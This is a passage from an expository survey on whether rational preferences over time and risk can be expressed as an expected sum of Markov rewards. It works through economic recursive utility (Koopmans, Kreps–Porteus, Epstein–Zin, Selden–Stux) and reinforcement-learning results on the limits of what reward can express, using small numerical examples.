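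Temporal indifference places two requirements on an agent's preferences. First, earlier steps must not change how the agent ranks lotteries over what follows, except that some steps may make everything afterwards irrelevant. Second, no step may increase how much the rest matters.

One argument for the first demand is practical. Pitis observes that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, an observer could infer little about future behaviour from past behaviour, and learning would be impossible. An agent whose tastes could change completely with every new history could never reuse what it had learned.

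Still, many sensible people would reject the axiom. The pancake eater prefers pancakes to porridge, except on the day after eating pancakes. Someone who would rather stay at home than go out may prefer going out after promising to meet a friend. A judge prefers punishment to acquittal only if there was a crime. In known counterexamples to Markov reward, one action is desirable only if the agent acts a certain way elsewhere, which breaks the axiom for the same reason.

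The usual reply is to include the relevant past in the current state. If the agent's observation includes yesterday's breakfast, "pancakes after porridge" and "pancakes after pancakes" become different steps, and they can have rewards of 3 and 1. Pitis gives a general method, which groups together all histories that end in the same state and after which the agent ranks every future policy in the same way, and treats each group as a new state. By construction, preferences then depend on the past only through the current state. But there may be infinitely many groups even when the original states are few, and in the worst case each new state has to record the entire history, so the reward depends on the whole history again. A designer therefore has to work out how much memory a goal needs, which is one day for breakfast but could be a lifetime for keeping promises.

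People can also violate the axiom for reasons unrelated to what happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues mention people who prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. If each idle day has the same discount $\gamma$, the hundred days of waiting multiply both options by $\gamma^{100}$ and cannot reverse their order. This violation is harder to defend than the pancake eater's, because these people plan to wait and then abandon the plan when the day comes, although they have learned nothing new.

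The second demand, that $\gamma(t)$ never exceeds 1, is easier to reject. Differences between possible futures may well matter more to a new parent than they did before the birth, which would make $\gamma(t)$ greater than 1. Rescaling utility wouldn't change this, because the scale cancels out of $\gamma(t)$. Memorylessness and Pitis's version of the theorem both allow multipliers above 1.

A constant discount requires a further axiom. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) states it as Fixed Discount Indifference, under which a single discount factor, above 0 and at most 1, applies at every step. Bowling and colleagues show that even ordinary tasks can violate this axiom, such as episodic problems, where the discount is positive during the episode and drops to 0 at the end.

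An agent can also accept the axiom about time and reject one of the other four. Suppose it regards some disaster as so bad that no gain could justify any increase in its probability. Then no lottery between the disaster and a very good outcome is exactly as good as a fairly good outcome, so continuity fails. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the recursion still holds in a modified form. The reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, with safety first, and the multiplier becomes a matrix. The agent uses the later numbers only to break ties in the earlier ones. Continuity therefore makes the reward a single number, and the axiom about time lets the agent collect it step by step.

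Independence raises a subtler difficulty, because a policy that chooses at random counts as a lottery. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for keeping choices random. Under a standard version of the bonus, a choice between two actions worth 1 each is worth $1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$, whereas averaging gives 1. An agent that actually had this preference would violate independence. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes to apply independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. Having options can be worth more than facing a lottery with the same odds, because the agent can still change its mind. The 2019 recursion then still holds for policies that don't randomize, and further axioms about choice yield the bonus. One of these axioms relates the probability of an action to how much value the agent would lose without it, which Pitis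 acknowledges is a strong assumption.

### Histories without an end

Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers finite histories, but many tasks have no last step. For these tasks, they compare policies by eventual preference. One policy is at least as good as another if there is some time $N$ such that, for every $n \ge N$, the agent weakly prefers the first policy's lottery over $n$-step histories to the second's. The agent's preference may reverse repeatedly before $N$.

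Suppose policy A receives a reward of −100 at the outset and then earns 1 per step, while policy B earns 0.9 per step, with no discounting. B has the higher total for the first thousand steps, but A leads forever after that, so A is the better policy. Bowling and colleagues prove that the policy with the higher average reward always takes a permanent lead eventually. If the averages are equal, a policy can still be better if it keeps a lasting lead in total reward, for example by collecting an extra 5 once and otherwise earning the same as the other policy.

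Eventual preference doesn't rank every pair of policies. If one policy alternately earns +1 and −1, so that its total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and another earns ½ once and then nothing, the lead changes at every step and neither policy is eventually preferred. So an agent can have complete preferences over finite histories and still neither prefer one of two policies nor be indifferent between them. A constant discount factor below 1 removes most such cases, because if rewards are bounded, both totals converge, and one policy eventually stays ahead unless the limits are equal.

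Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call eventual preference a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but only one choice among several. Another is horizon continuity, the seventh of Pitis's axioms, which requires that the utility of following policy $\Pi$ for $n$ steps and then switching to $\Omega$ approach the utility of following $\Pi$ forever as $n$ grows. The very distant future must therefore count for almost nothing. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward violates this axiom, because however long it follows $\Pi$ before switching, its long-run average is that of $\Omega$. Eventual preference allows such an agent, so whether a goal that never discounts the future can be rational depends on which of the two rules one adopts.

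## The case from economics for recursions that are not expected sums

The Bellman equation averages the values of the possible next states and adds that average, discounted, to the immediate reward. Many economists regard both steps as optional. In their view, an agent can plan consistently, and can find its best plan by working backwards from the end, without maximizing any expected sum.

Their more general rule, recursive utility, is

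$$V_t = W\big(c_t,\; \mu(V_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at date $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ is the value of what follows, which may still be uncertain. The function $\mu$ turns that uncertain value into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is equally good. The function $W$, the time aggregator, combines current consumption with that certainty equivalent. The Bellman equation is the case in which $\mu$ is the average and $W(c, x) = u(c) + \gamma x$.

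Working backwards requires only that $W$ and $\mu$ never fall when a continuation improves. Suppose tomorrow will bring sun or rain. If a better plan for rain can never make the whole plan worse, the agent can find the best plan for each kind of weather separately and then choose today's action. Averages have this property, and so does the minimum. A very cautious agent could therefore value tomorrow at its worst possible outcome and still plan this way.

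### Discounted sums without risk

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied how to rank riskless streams, which are infinite lists of what an agent or a society consumes at each date. He showed that a few simple postulates about the ranking imply impatience for broad classes of streams.

His best-known postulate, stationarity, is the memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh with deterministic streams in place of lotteries. If two streams share a first item, dropping it and moving every later item one date earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

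Stationarity alone does not make utility a sum. *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2005) combines it with the condition that preferences over today's consumption and over the future do not depend on each other. If $c \cdot x$ is the stream that starts with $c$ and continues with $x$, its utility has the form $U(c \cdot x) = W(u(c), U(x))$, where $W$ can be any suitable increasing function. The discount factor is the slope of $W$ in its second argument, and it can vary with how well off the agent is.

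Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, identify the condition that turns the aggregator into a sum. They call it initial-tradeoff independence: how an agent trades off today against tomorrow must not depend on what comes from the third day onwards. To see how this can fail, take someone who discounts the future by 0.8 after an ordinary day but by 0.5 after a day without food. They must choose between 4 units today and none tomorrow, or 1 unit today and 2 tomorrow. If nothing follows, the options are worth 4 and $1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$, so they take the 4 units. If 2 units a day follow forever, the future from day three is worth $2/(1 - 0.8) = 10$. The options are then worth

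$$4 + 0.8\,(0 + 0.5 \times 10) = 8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 0.8\,(2 + 0.8 \times 10) = 9,$$

and the choice reverses. This person satisfies stationarity, because a better future always improves the total, but no constant discount factor fits.

With both conditions in place, the discounted sum follows in two steps. Today and tomorrow form a group that the agent can judge without looking at other dates, and by stationarity so do tomorrow and the day after. Overlapping groups of this kind force utility into the additive form $v_1(c_1) + v_2(c_2) + v_3(c_3) + \cdots$. Stationarity then applies again. Dropping a shared first item must leave the ranking unchanged, so $v_2(c_2) + v_3(c_3) + \cdots$ must rank continuations exactly as $v_1(c_2) + v_2(c_3) + \cdots$ does. Two such sums can differ only by constants and a common positive scale. Call the scale $\gamma$. Each $v$ is then $\gamma$ times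 the one before it, apart from constants that don't matter, and the result is

$$u(c_1) + \gamma\,u(c_2) + \gamma^2 u(c_3) + \cdots.$$

Bleichrodt and colleagues needed further conditions to keep the total over an infinite horizon finite, including one that the sufficiently remote future hardly affects preference. They also repaired Koopmans's proof. He had never stated exactly which streams the preferences covered, and his axioms unintentionally implied that utility is bounded.

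*The Koopmans Axiomatization*, by Fonseca, treats dates as generations and gives an ethical reason for a rational planner to be impatient. Without discounting, a planner could justify ruining one generation to give every later one a minuscule gain, because an infinite number of minuscule gains outweighs any finite loss. Koopmans's sensitivity postulate, by which a change in the first period alone can matter, is meant to prevent this. Fonseca also raises the objection that discounting can excuse environmental damage whose victims will live millions of years from now.

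Koopmans's theorem does not determine how the agent values a gamble. If $S$ is the discounted sum, then $\sqrt{S}$ ranks all certain streams in the same order. But a fair coin flip between streams with totals of 676 and 576 is as good as a sure 626 for an agent that maximizes the expected value of $S$, and only as good as a sure 625 for one that maximizes the expected value of $\sqrt{S}$. Deriving an expected sum from the theorem therefore requires an additional assumption about risk.

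### How people actually discount

Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model. People violate it if they would wait an extra day for \$110 only when that day is far off.

A common way to model them is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At each date the agent maximizes

$$u(c_t) + \delta\,\big[\gamma\,u(c_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 u(c_{t+2}) + \cdots\big], \qquad 0 < \delta < 1,$$

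so that everything later than now takes an extra cut. Let $\delta$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 1, and suppose one apple is worth 10 and two are worth 15. Today, one apple now beats two tomorrow by 10 to 7.5. Seen from today, however, two apples on day 31 beat one on day 30 by 7.5 to 5. When day 30 arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the single apple. Backus and colleagues point out that these preferences have no stationary recursive form, because the agent at one date disagrees with the agent at the next.

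Pitis cites a 2002 review of such evidence by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, which concluded that discounted utility "has little empirical support" as an account of human behaviour. Pitis replies that people violate many standards of rationality, so their violations do not refute discounting as a standard. The reply is fair, but it could defend almost any axiom. The evidence also does little to support the economists' alternatives. Most forms of recursive utility replace the expected sum but keep stationarity, so a person who abandons a plan on day 30 is as much a problem for them as for the Bellman equation.

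### A coin seen early or late

The case against expected sums depends instead on what happens when risk and time combine. Suppose that an agent will certainly consume 576 at date 1. A fair coin decides whether it consumes 100 or 0 at date 2. There is no discounting, and the agent can't do anything differently once it knows how the coin landed. It values plans by the rule

$$V_t = c_t + \big(E\sqrt{V_{t+1}}\,\big)^2.$$

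If the agent sees the coin only at date 2, then at date 1 it faces a gamble between 100 and 0. The gamble's certainty equivalent is $(\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0)^2 = 25$, so the plan is worth $576 + 25 = 601$. If the agent sees the coin before date 1, its future is then worth either 676 or 576. The square roots of these values are 26 and 24, which average 25, so the plan is worth $25^2 = 625$. An expected sum gives $576 + 50 = 626$ in both cases.

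The agent prefers early news because its dislike of a gamble depends on how large the gamble is compared with everything else at stake. It finds a coin flip between 100 and 0 much riskier than one between 676 and 576, although the outcomes differ by 100 in both.

No expected utility over consumption streams can reproduce this preference. Whether the news comes early or late, the agent gets the stream (576, 100) or (576, 0), each with probability one half. The two plans are the same lottery, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function. The economist Dillenberger points out more generally that the standard model is a theory of choice among probability distributions over final outcomes, and therefore does not account for how uncertainty resolves.

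The axiom that the agent gives up is reduction. By reduction, an agent treats a lottery that resolves in several stages as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities, even when the stages fall on different dates. This axiom is easy to miss in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory because they build it into the definition of a lottery. The agent still satisfies independence at each stage. With $w_t$ for $\sqrt{V_t}$, the rule becomes

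$$w_t = \sqrt{c_t + (E\,w_{t+1})^2},$$

and the agent ranks the lotteries that are about to resolve by the expected value of $w$, as the vNM theorem prescribes.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents of this kind. Their lotteries specify when each piece of uncertainty resolves as well as the probabilities. The agent satisfies the vNM axioms at each date, and its preferences at one date agree with those at the next. It follows that utility obeys

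$$V_t = U\big(c_t,\; E\,V_{t+1}\big),$$

where $U$ rises with its second argument but need not do so in a straight line. The shape of $U$ decides whether the agent wants to know early. Suppose that the future will be worth $a$ or $b$ with equal chances. Early news gives $\tfrac12 U(c,a) + \tfrac12 U(c,b)$, while late news gives $U(c, \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b)$. If $U$ curves upwards in its second argument, early news is better, and if it curves downwards, late news is better. In the coin example the curve is $\sqrt{576 + x^2}$, which bends upwards. It passes through 24 at $x = 0$ and 26 at $x = 10$, and at $x = 5$ it is about 24.5, below the midpoint of 25.

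If an agent never cares when uncertainty is resolved, $U$ must therefore be a straight line in $x$, $U(c, x) = r(c) + m(c)\,x$. This is a reward plus a multiplier on the expected future, the same recursion that follows from memorylessness for lotteries over trajectories. So indifference to timing reduces the Kreps–Porteus recursion to expected utility, with a discount that may depend on what the agent consumes.

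The example still counts against reward if its outcomes are described more finely, but the axiom that fails is a different one. In the histories of Bowling and colleagues, seeing the coin early and seeing it late are different observations, so a utility function could score them differently. Let $L$ be the late coin, and let $M$ be a sure 601 at date 1 with nothing afterwards. The agent is indifferent between them. Let $N$ be the history in which the agent gets 576, sees tails at date 2 and gets nothing more. Mix each of $L$ and $M$ half and half with $N$.

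The mixture of $L$ and $N$ is a late coin with a one-quarter chance of paying, worth $576 + (\tfrac14 \times 10)^2 = 582.25$. In the mixture of $M$ and $N$, the agent finds out at date 1 whether it has 601 or 576, so beforehand the mixture is worth $(\tfrac12\sqrt{601} + \tfrac12\sqrt{576})^2 \approx 588.4$. The agent prefers the mixture with $M$, whereas independence would make it indifferent. It therefore violates reduction if outcomes are streams of consumption, and independence if they are histories of observations, so it does not maximize an expected sum of rewards under either description.

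### Separating risk from time

The practical reason for giving up expected sums has more to do with money than with suspense. Under expected discounted utility, a single curve $u$ determines both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. These attitudes seem to be different. A person might refuse to bet on their salary but happily live cheaply for ten years to live well for the next ten.

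Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separated the two with a special case of the Kreps–Porteus recursion. Philippe Weil published a version a year later. Its usual form is

$$V_t = \Big[(1-\gamma)\,c_t^{\,\rho} + \gamma\,\big(E\,V_{t+1}^{\,\alpha}\big)^{\rho/\alpha}\Big]^{1/\rho}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ appears only where the agent averages over chance, and $1-\alpha$ is the agent's relative risk aversion. The parameter $\rho$ controls how the agent combines present and future. It sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how readily the agent moves consumption between dates in response to the interest rate. Both parameters are below 1 and nonzero (the formula has a separate limiting form at 0). The coin example is a boundary case, with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, $\rho = 1$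 and both weights set to 1.

Suppose two dates have equal weight and $\rho = -1$. Consuming 150 at one date and 50 at the other is then as good as consuming 75 at both. If instead a coin toss before the first date decides whether the agent consumes 150 at both dates or 50 at both, the value of that gamble depends on $\alpha$ alone.

| Relative risk aversion, $1-\alpha$ | 150 at one date, 50 at the other | Coin flip between 150 at both dates and 50 at both |
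| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 75 | 54.0 |

An agent with additive expected utility can match only the middle row. If it values the uneven stream at 75, it must also value the gamble at 75.

The middle row is the case $\alpha = \rho$, and the algebra shows why. Raise both sides of the Epstein–Zin formula to the power $\rho$, divide by $\rho$ so that larger still means better when $\rho$ is negative, and write $\hat V$ for $V^\rho/\rho$. When $\alpha = \rho$, the exponent $\rho/\alpha$ is 1 and

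$$\hat V_t = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{c_t^{\,\rho}}{\rho} + \gamma\,E\,\hat V_{t+1}.$$

This is the Bellman equation with a reward of $(1-\gamma)\,c^\rho/\rho$. When nothing is uncertain, the same change of scale works for any $\alpha$, because there is no expectation to take. Every Epstein–Zin agent therefore behaves like a maximizer of discounted reward when its choices involve no risk.

Economists adopted the formula because it fits financial data better than additive expected utility does. Chen, Favilukis and Ludvigson's *An Estimation of Economic Models with Recursive Preferences* estimates a relative risk aversion between 17 and 60 and an elasticity of substitution above 1. Additive expected utility can't produce both estimates, because it makes each quantity the reciprocal of the other. A risk aversion of 17 would mean an elasticity of about 0.06.

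### What early news is worth

Separating risk aversion from the elasticity of substitution also gives an agent a preference about when it receives news. An Epstein–Zin agent prefers early news when its risk aversion exceeds the reciprocal of its elasticity of substitution, and late news when its risk aversion is below that reciprocal. Chen and colleagues estimate risk aversion far above the reciprocal, which implies a preference for early news. Economists who use the formula to explain share prices are therefore also making a claim about how people feel about waiting for news. Epstein and Zin warned that attitudes to timing seem intertwined with attitudes to risk and substitution.

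Larry Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki turned this into an objection in 2014. They measured the timing premium, the fraction of all consumption that an agent would give up to have every risk resolved early. In the coin example it is $1 - 601/625$, or about 4%. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports that the three economists found a premium of about 30% of lifetime consumption for a leading model of asset prices with standard parameters. People would be giving this up for news they could not use, because the consumption in question is already settled except for chance. Early news about income can be very valuable because it helps people plan, and an agent that maximizes expected reward would give up some consumption for that too.

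Kubler and colleagues also describe a more direct test, a 2022 laboratory experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer. Roughly 40% of the subjects were indifferent to timing. The other 60% cared about it, which expected utility over consumption streams rules out. The Epstein–Zin formula, the best-known one that allows for such preferences, predicted poorly who cared and how much. Meissner and Pfeiffer measured each person's attitudes to risk and to time separately and used the formula to predict that person's timing premium, but the predictions correlated negatively with the premiums they observed.

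Kubler and colleagues study a rule, which Selden and Stux proposed in 1978, that keeps the separation of risk from time but drops the taste for early news. The agent replaces the uncertain consumption at each future date with its certainty equivalent as of today, then adds up the discounted utilities of those sure amounts. With the same square roots and no discounting, the coin plan is worth $576 + 25 = 601$ whenever the news comes.

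But the agent may not stick to its plans. Suppose it will see the result of a coin toss before date 1. On heads, it gets nothing at date 1 and 100 at date 2. On tails, it can have either 30 at date 1 or 25 at date 2. Before the toss, a plan to take the 25 is worth $(\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 5)^2 = 56.25$, and a plan to take the 30 is worth $(\tfrac12\sqrt{30})^2 + 25 = 32.5$. The agent therefore plans to take the 25, which makes date 2 less risky. Once the coin has landed on tails, there is no risk left to reduce, so the agent takes the 30.

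| Rule | Keeps to its plans | Separates risk from time | Indifferent to when risk resolves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected discounted utility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epstein–Zin with $\alpha \neq \rho$ | Yes | Yes, but the two attitudes also fix the taste for timing | No |
| Selden–Stux | Not always | Yes | Yes |

Kubler and colleagues argue that no standard model can have all three properties for every possible choice, but that the conflict may matter less in practice. They consider an investor who divides wealth between consumption and assets. If the best portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return in every state that can occur at a given date, then under standard forms of utility a Selden–Stux investor keeps to its plans and buys exactly what an Epstein–Zin investor would. When they relaxed that condition in simulations with a risk aversion of 10, inconsistency reduced the investor's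 welfare by about 1% for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75 and by about 4% for an elasticity of 1.5.

Their result weakens one argument for the Epstein–Zin formula. If consumption growth is independent across periods and always has the same distribution, both rules predict the same asset returns. A good fit to such returns is evidence for separating risk from time, but it can't show that anyone would pay for early news.

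### Preferences that carry a memory

Under all of these rules, as under a Markov reward, the past doesn't affect how the agent judges the future. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) drops this restriction. It lets the agent's patience and attitude to risk both depend on everything that has happened so far in a finite-horizon MDP.

Haskell uses six axioms, which do not include vNM independence. First, the agent can rank all "life paths", each of which is a history together with a plan for the future, completely and transitively. Second, the ranking is continuous. Third, it is dynamically consistent: if one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is at least as good from today's standpoint. Fourth, at the last date, the ranking agrees with a given function that scores complete histories. Fifth, more consumption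 now is better if the plan for later changes to keep future utility the same. (The plan may need to change because a richer diet today might make tomorrow's ordinary dinner less satisfying.) Sixth, today's consumption doesn't affect how the agent ranks risky future utilities.

Together with a technical assumption that every risky continuation has a sure equivalent among the available plans, these axioms give

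$$U_t\big(h, (c, f)\big) = W_t\big(h,\, c,\, M_t(h,\, U_{t+1})\big),$$

where $h$ is the history, $c$ is consumption now and $f$ is the plan for afterwards. The function $M_t$ summarizes the risk in next period's utility, and $W_t$ combines the result with the present. This is the recursion from the beginning of the section, except that both functions can now depend on the past.

A recursion over whole histories is of little use if there are trillions of them, so Haskell groups histories. Two histories belong to the same group if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain in the same group after any shared next step. Haskell proves that these groups are the coarsest summary of the past that still lets a recursion reproduce the agent's utilities. Pitis's construction instead grouped histories by how the agent ranks future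 policies.

A farmer might value an uncertain harvest at its average until a drought comes, and at its worst case forever after. If each season is either wet or dry, there are $2^{10} = 1024$ possible weather records after ten seasons. If the past matters in no other way, these records fall into three groups: no drought so far, a drought now, and a wet season now with a drought earlier. A Bellman recursion over the three groups finds a policy at least as good as any that uses the full record, provided the farmer's options also depend only on the group. If past spending limits what the farmer can afford, the state must include wealth as well as the group.

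The farmer example shows the limits of defending the reward hypothesis by adding information to the state. Adding yesterday's breakfast was enough to restore a Markov reward for the person who dislikes pancakes two days running. Adding "has seen a drought" gives the farmer a Bellman recursion, but that recursion takes the minimum over next season's harvests, whereas an expected sum would take an average. A richer state can account for preferences that depend on the past, but it doesn't change how the agent treats risk. The axioms also don't guarantee a small number of groups of histories, and for some preferences every history is its own group.

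When there is no last date, recursions of this general kind can also have more than one solution. Suppose an agent consumes 4 at every date and its aggregator is $W(c, x) = \sqrt{c\,x}$. A constant value must satisfy $V = \sqrt{4V}$, which has two solutions, 4 and 0. Repeatedly applying the rule to a first guess of 1 gives 2, then 2.83, then 3.36, and approaches 4, but a first guess of 0 stays at 0. By contrast, the recursion for a discounted sum with bounded rewards has only one bounded solution. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis, in *Do not Blame Bellman*, prove that such multiple values arise only because several different utility functions, each legitimate, fit the same aggregator. They argue for privileging the largest solution, which here values the stream at 4.

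## The case that many preferences have no reward function

Economists who use recursive utility give up the expected sum because of how people treat risk and time. Critics within reinforcement learning usually start instead from a task that a designer might sensibly set, and prove that no Markov reward expresses it. The proofs are sound, but people dispute whether they use the right definition of "task", and whether a rational designer would want the tasks that Markov reward can't express.

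In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. If Alice cares which failures are worse, she has to specify more than the best policy. In a grid with one goal square and one square on fire, for example, she would rather Bob stood still forever than walked straight into the fire. Abel and colleagues therefore study three richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

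### Acceptable and unacceptable policies

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. Suppose Bob starts in the left of two rooms and can never reach the right one. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. A policy that takes action 2 in both rooms leads to the same behaviour, so it earns the same reward, and no reward function Alice chooses can make it worse.

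Bowling and colleagues reply that Alice has broken one of their assumptions rather than an axiom. They assume that preferences over policies follow from preferences over the histories those policies produce, and here the two policies produce identical histories. This assumption seems a minor restriction, because if Bob has any chance of reaching the right-hand room, the two policies give different lotteries, and Alice can single out hers by rewarding each prescribed action.

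The other counterexample is harder to dismiss. Bob now alternates between the two rooms whatever he does, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two rooms. Let $L_1$ be the total discounted reward that Bob collects on the left if he always takes action 1 there, and define $L_2$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same way. Then

$$(L_1 + R_2) + (L_2 + R_1) = (L_1 + R_1) + (L_2 + R_2).$$

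The left side adds the values of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the values of the two unacceptable ones. Because the two sides are equal, if both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, both unacceptable ones must have it too. Requiring only that each acceptable policy have a higher value than each unacceptable one also fails, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

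That looser standard does help with some other tasks. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except taking action 2 in both rooms. No reward function makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, but a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 ranks all three above the fourth.

A more natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where Alice doesn't mind which direction Bob picks. If going north and going east are both optimal everywhere, then so is any zigzag between them, which Alice doesn't want. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if Alice can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. The rule also excludes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability", because any reward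 that makes the equal mixture optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

Bowling and colleagues point out that the two-room task violates the temporal indifference axiom, because Bob's action in the last room reverses the ranking of his actions in the next. As with the pancake eater, enlarging the state fixes this. If the state includes Bob's previous action, Alice can give a reward of +1 whenever he does something different from last time, and he will then take one action in the left room and the other in the right room forever. With the same addition to the state on the grid, she can give +1 whenever he repeats his last direction. But Alice then has to know what Bob remembers, and Abel and colleagues leave open the case where she doesn't.

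Alice can check whether she needs the extra memory. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times the expected discounted number of times the pair occurs. Her requirements are linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, so linear programming can either find rewards that satisfy them or show that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not a sample of what people want, however, so these failure rates are weak evidence about practical tasks.

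### Several objectives and one number

Suppose a designer wants a driverless taxi to be safe, punctual and economical, and has a separate reward for each aim. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can rank all policies, including those that randomize, in the same order as some rule for combining the separate expected totals. They prove that it can only do so if the rule amounts to a weighted sum,

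$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \cdots + w_k R_k(s,a).$$

The proof again relies on how often each state and action occur, because the expected total of any reward is a linear function of those frequencies. If a single reward ranks policies as the combined rule does, then two policies that score the same on every separate objective must also tie under that reward. A linear function that stays constant whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. Most of the technical work is showing that the available policies cover enough frequencies for this algebra to apply.

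A small example shows how the usual alternatives fail. Suppose one policy has expected totals of 4 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and another has 0 and 4. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected total of 2 on each objective.

| Rule | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the lower of the two totals | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the totals that reach 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
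| Maximize the second, keeping the first at 2 or more | 0 | 2 | Breaks the constraint |

All three rules rank the coin toss above both policies it mixes. Any single reward function gives the coin toss the average of the two policies' values, so the coin toss can't be better than both.

Lexicographic goals, which use the second objective only to break ties in the first, have no reward function for another reason. A policy with totals of $\varepsilon$ and 0 must beat one with 0 and 100, however small the positive number $\varepsilon$ is. This requires $w_1 \varepsilon > 100\,w_2$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, so $w_2$ can't be positive. But then the second objective can't break ties as it should. Skalse and Abate find exceptions only where the rule is trivial, such as when one objective is always the lowest or when every policy meets the constraint.

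Skalse and Abate's theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Harsanyi showed that if each person's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, each objective corresponds to a person, and its return on a history corresponds to that person's utility. They needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and preferences over every lottery on them, whereas an environment may have infinitely many histories and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries.

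Defenders of reward can also use the connection with Harsanyi to reply. Someone who follows the worst-case rule is indifferent between (4, 0) and (0, 4) but prefers a coin toss between them, which the independence axiom forbids. A defender can say that the rule is irrational and that reward functions should exclude it. This isn't obviously correct. A parent with one sweet and two children may well prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child, because the toss is fair. To reconcile that preference with the axiom, the defender would have to count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

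### A constraint that breaks independence

Constrained goals are common in engineering, and the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári raised them as a challenge to the reward hypothesis in 2020. The agent maximizes one expected reward while keeping another above some limit. Bowling and colleagues show how such a goal can violate independence in an environment where the agent twice chooses between L and R. Suppose the four possible histories have these totals:

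| History | Main reward | Second reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LL | 10 | −2 |
| LR | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 4 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 2 |

The expected second reward must not be negative, and any lottery that meets this constraint is better than any that doesn't. Let $A$ be an even chance of RL or RR. Its expected rewards are 2 and 1, so it meets the constraint. LL doesn't, so the agent prefers $A$. Now mix each of them half and half with RR:

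$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 RR: \; (1,\ 1.5), \qquad \tfrac12 LL + \tfrac12 RR: \; (5,\ 0).$$

Both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one with LL has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses. Continuity also fails, because no lottery between RL and LL is exactly as good as LR. The agent prefers RL to LR and LR to LL, but any chance of LL breaks the constraint and makes the lottery worse than LR.

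The reversal is more troubling when it happens over time. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent RR on tails and a choice between $A$ and LL on heads. Before the toss, the agent plans to choose LL, because the chance of RR makes up for the shortfall in the second reward. If the coin lands heads and the agent applies the constraint afresh, it switches to $A$. If it keeps to LL, that is only because of what would have happened on tails. Bowling and colleagues think that even people who reject independence should hesitate to let a goal depend on events that could have happened but didn't.

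Some constraints do seem to be about averages. If a city limits the average emissions of its taxis, a clean trip can make up for a dirty one. Both trips actually happen, so an outcome can be defined as everything the fleet does in a year. The city can then penalize exceeding the limit without violating independence, although the reward for a trip may have to depend on the running total.

An engineer may still prefer to keep the constraint. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that every set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some list of Markov rewards, even when no single reward can characterize it. In the two-room task, for example, Alice can count Bob's uses of action 1 and require the discounted count to be neither too high nor too low, which rules out using action 1 in both rooms or in neither.

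### Being able to go back

"You should always be able to return to the start" is a reasonable instruction for a robot exploring a building. The robot must remain able to return, but it doesn't have to do so. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what is possible rather than what happens.

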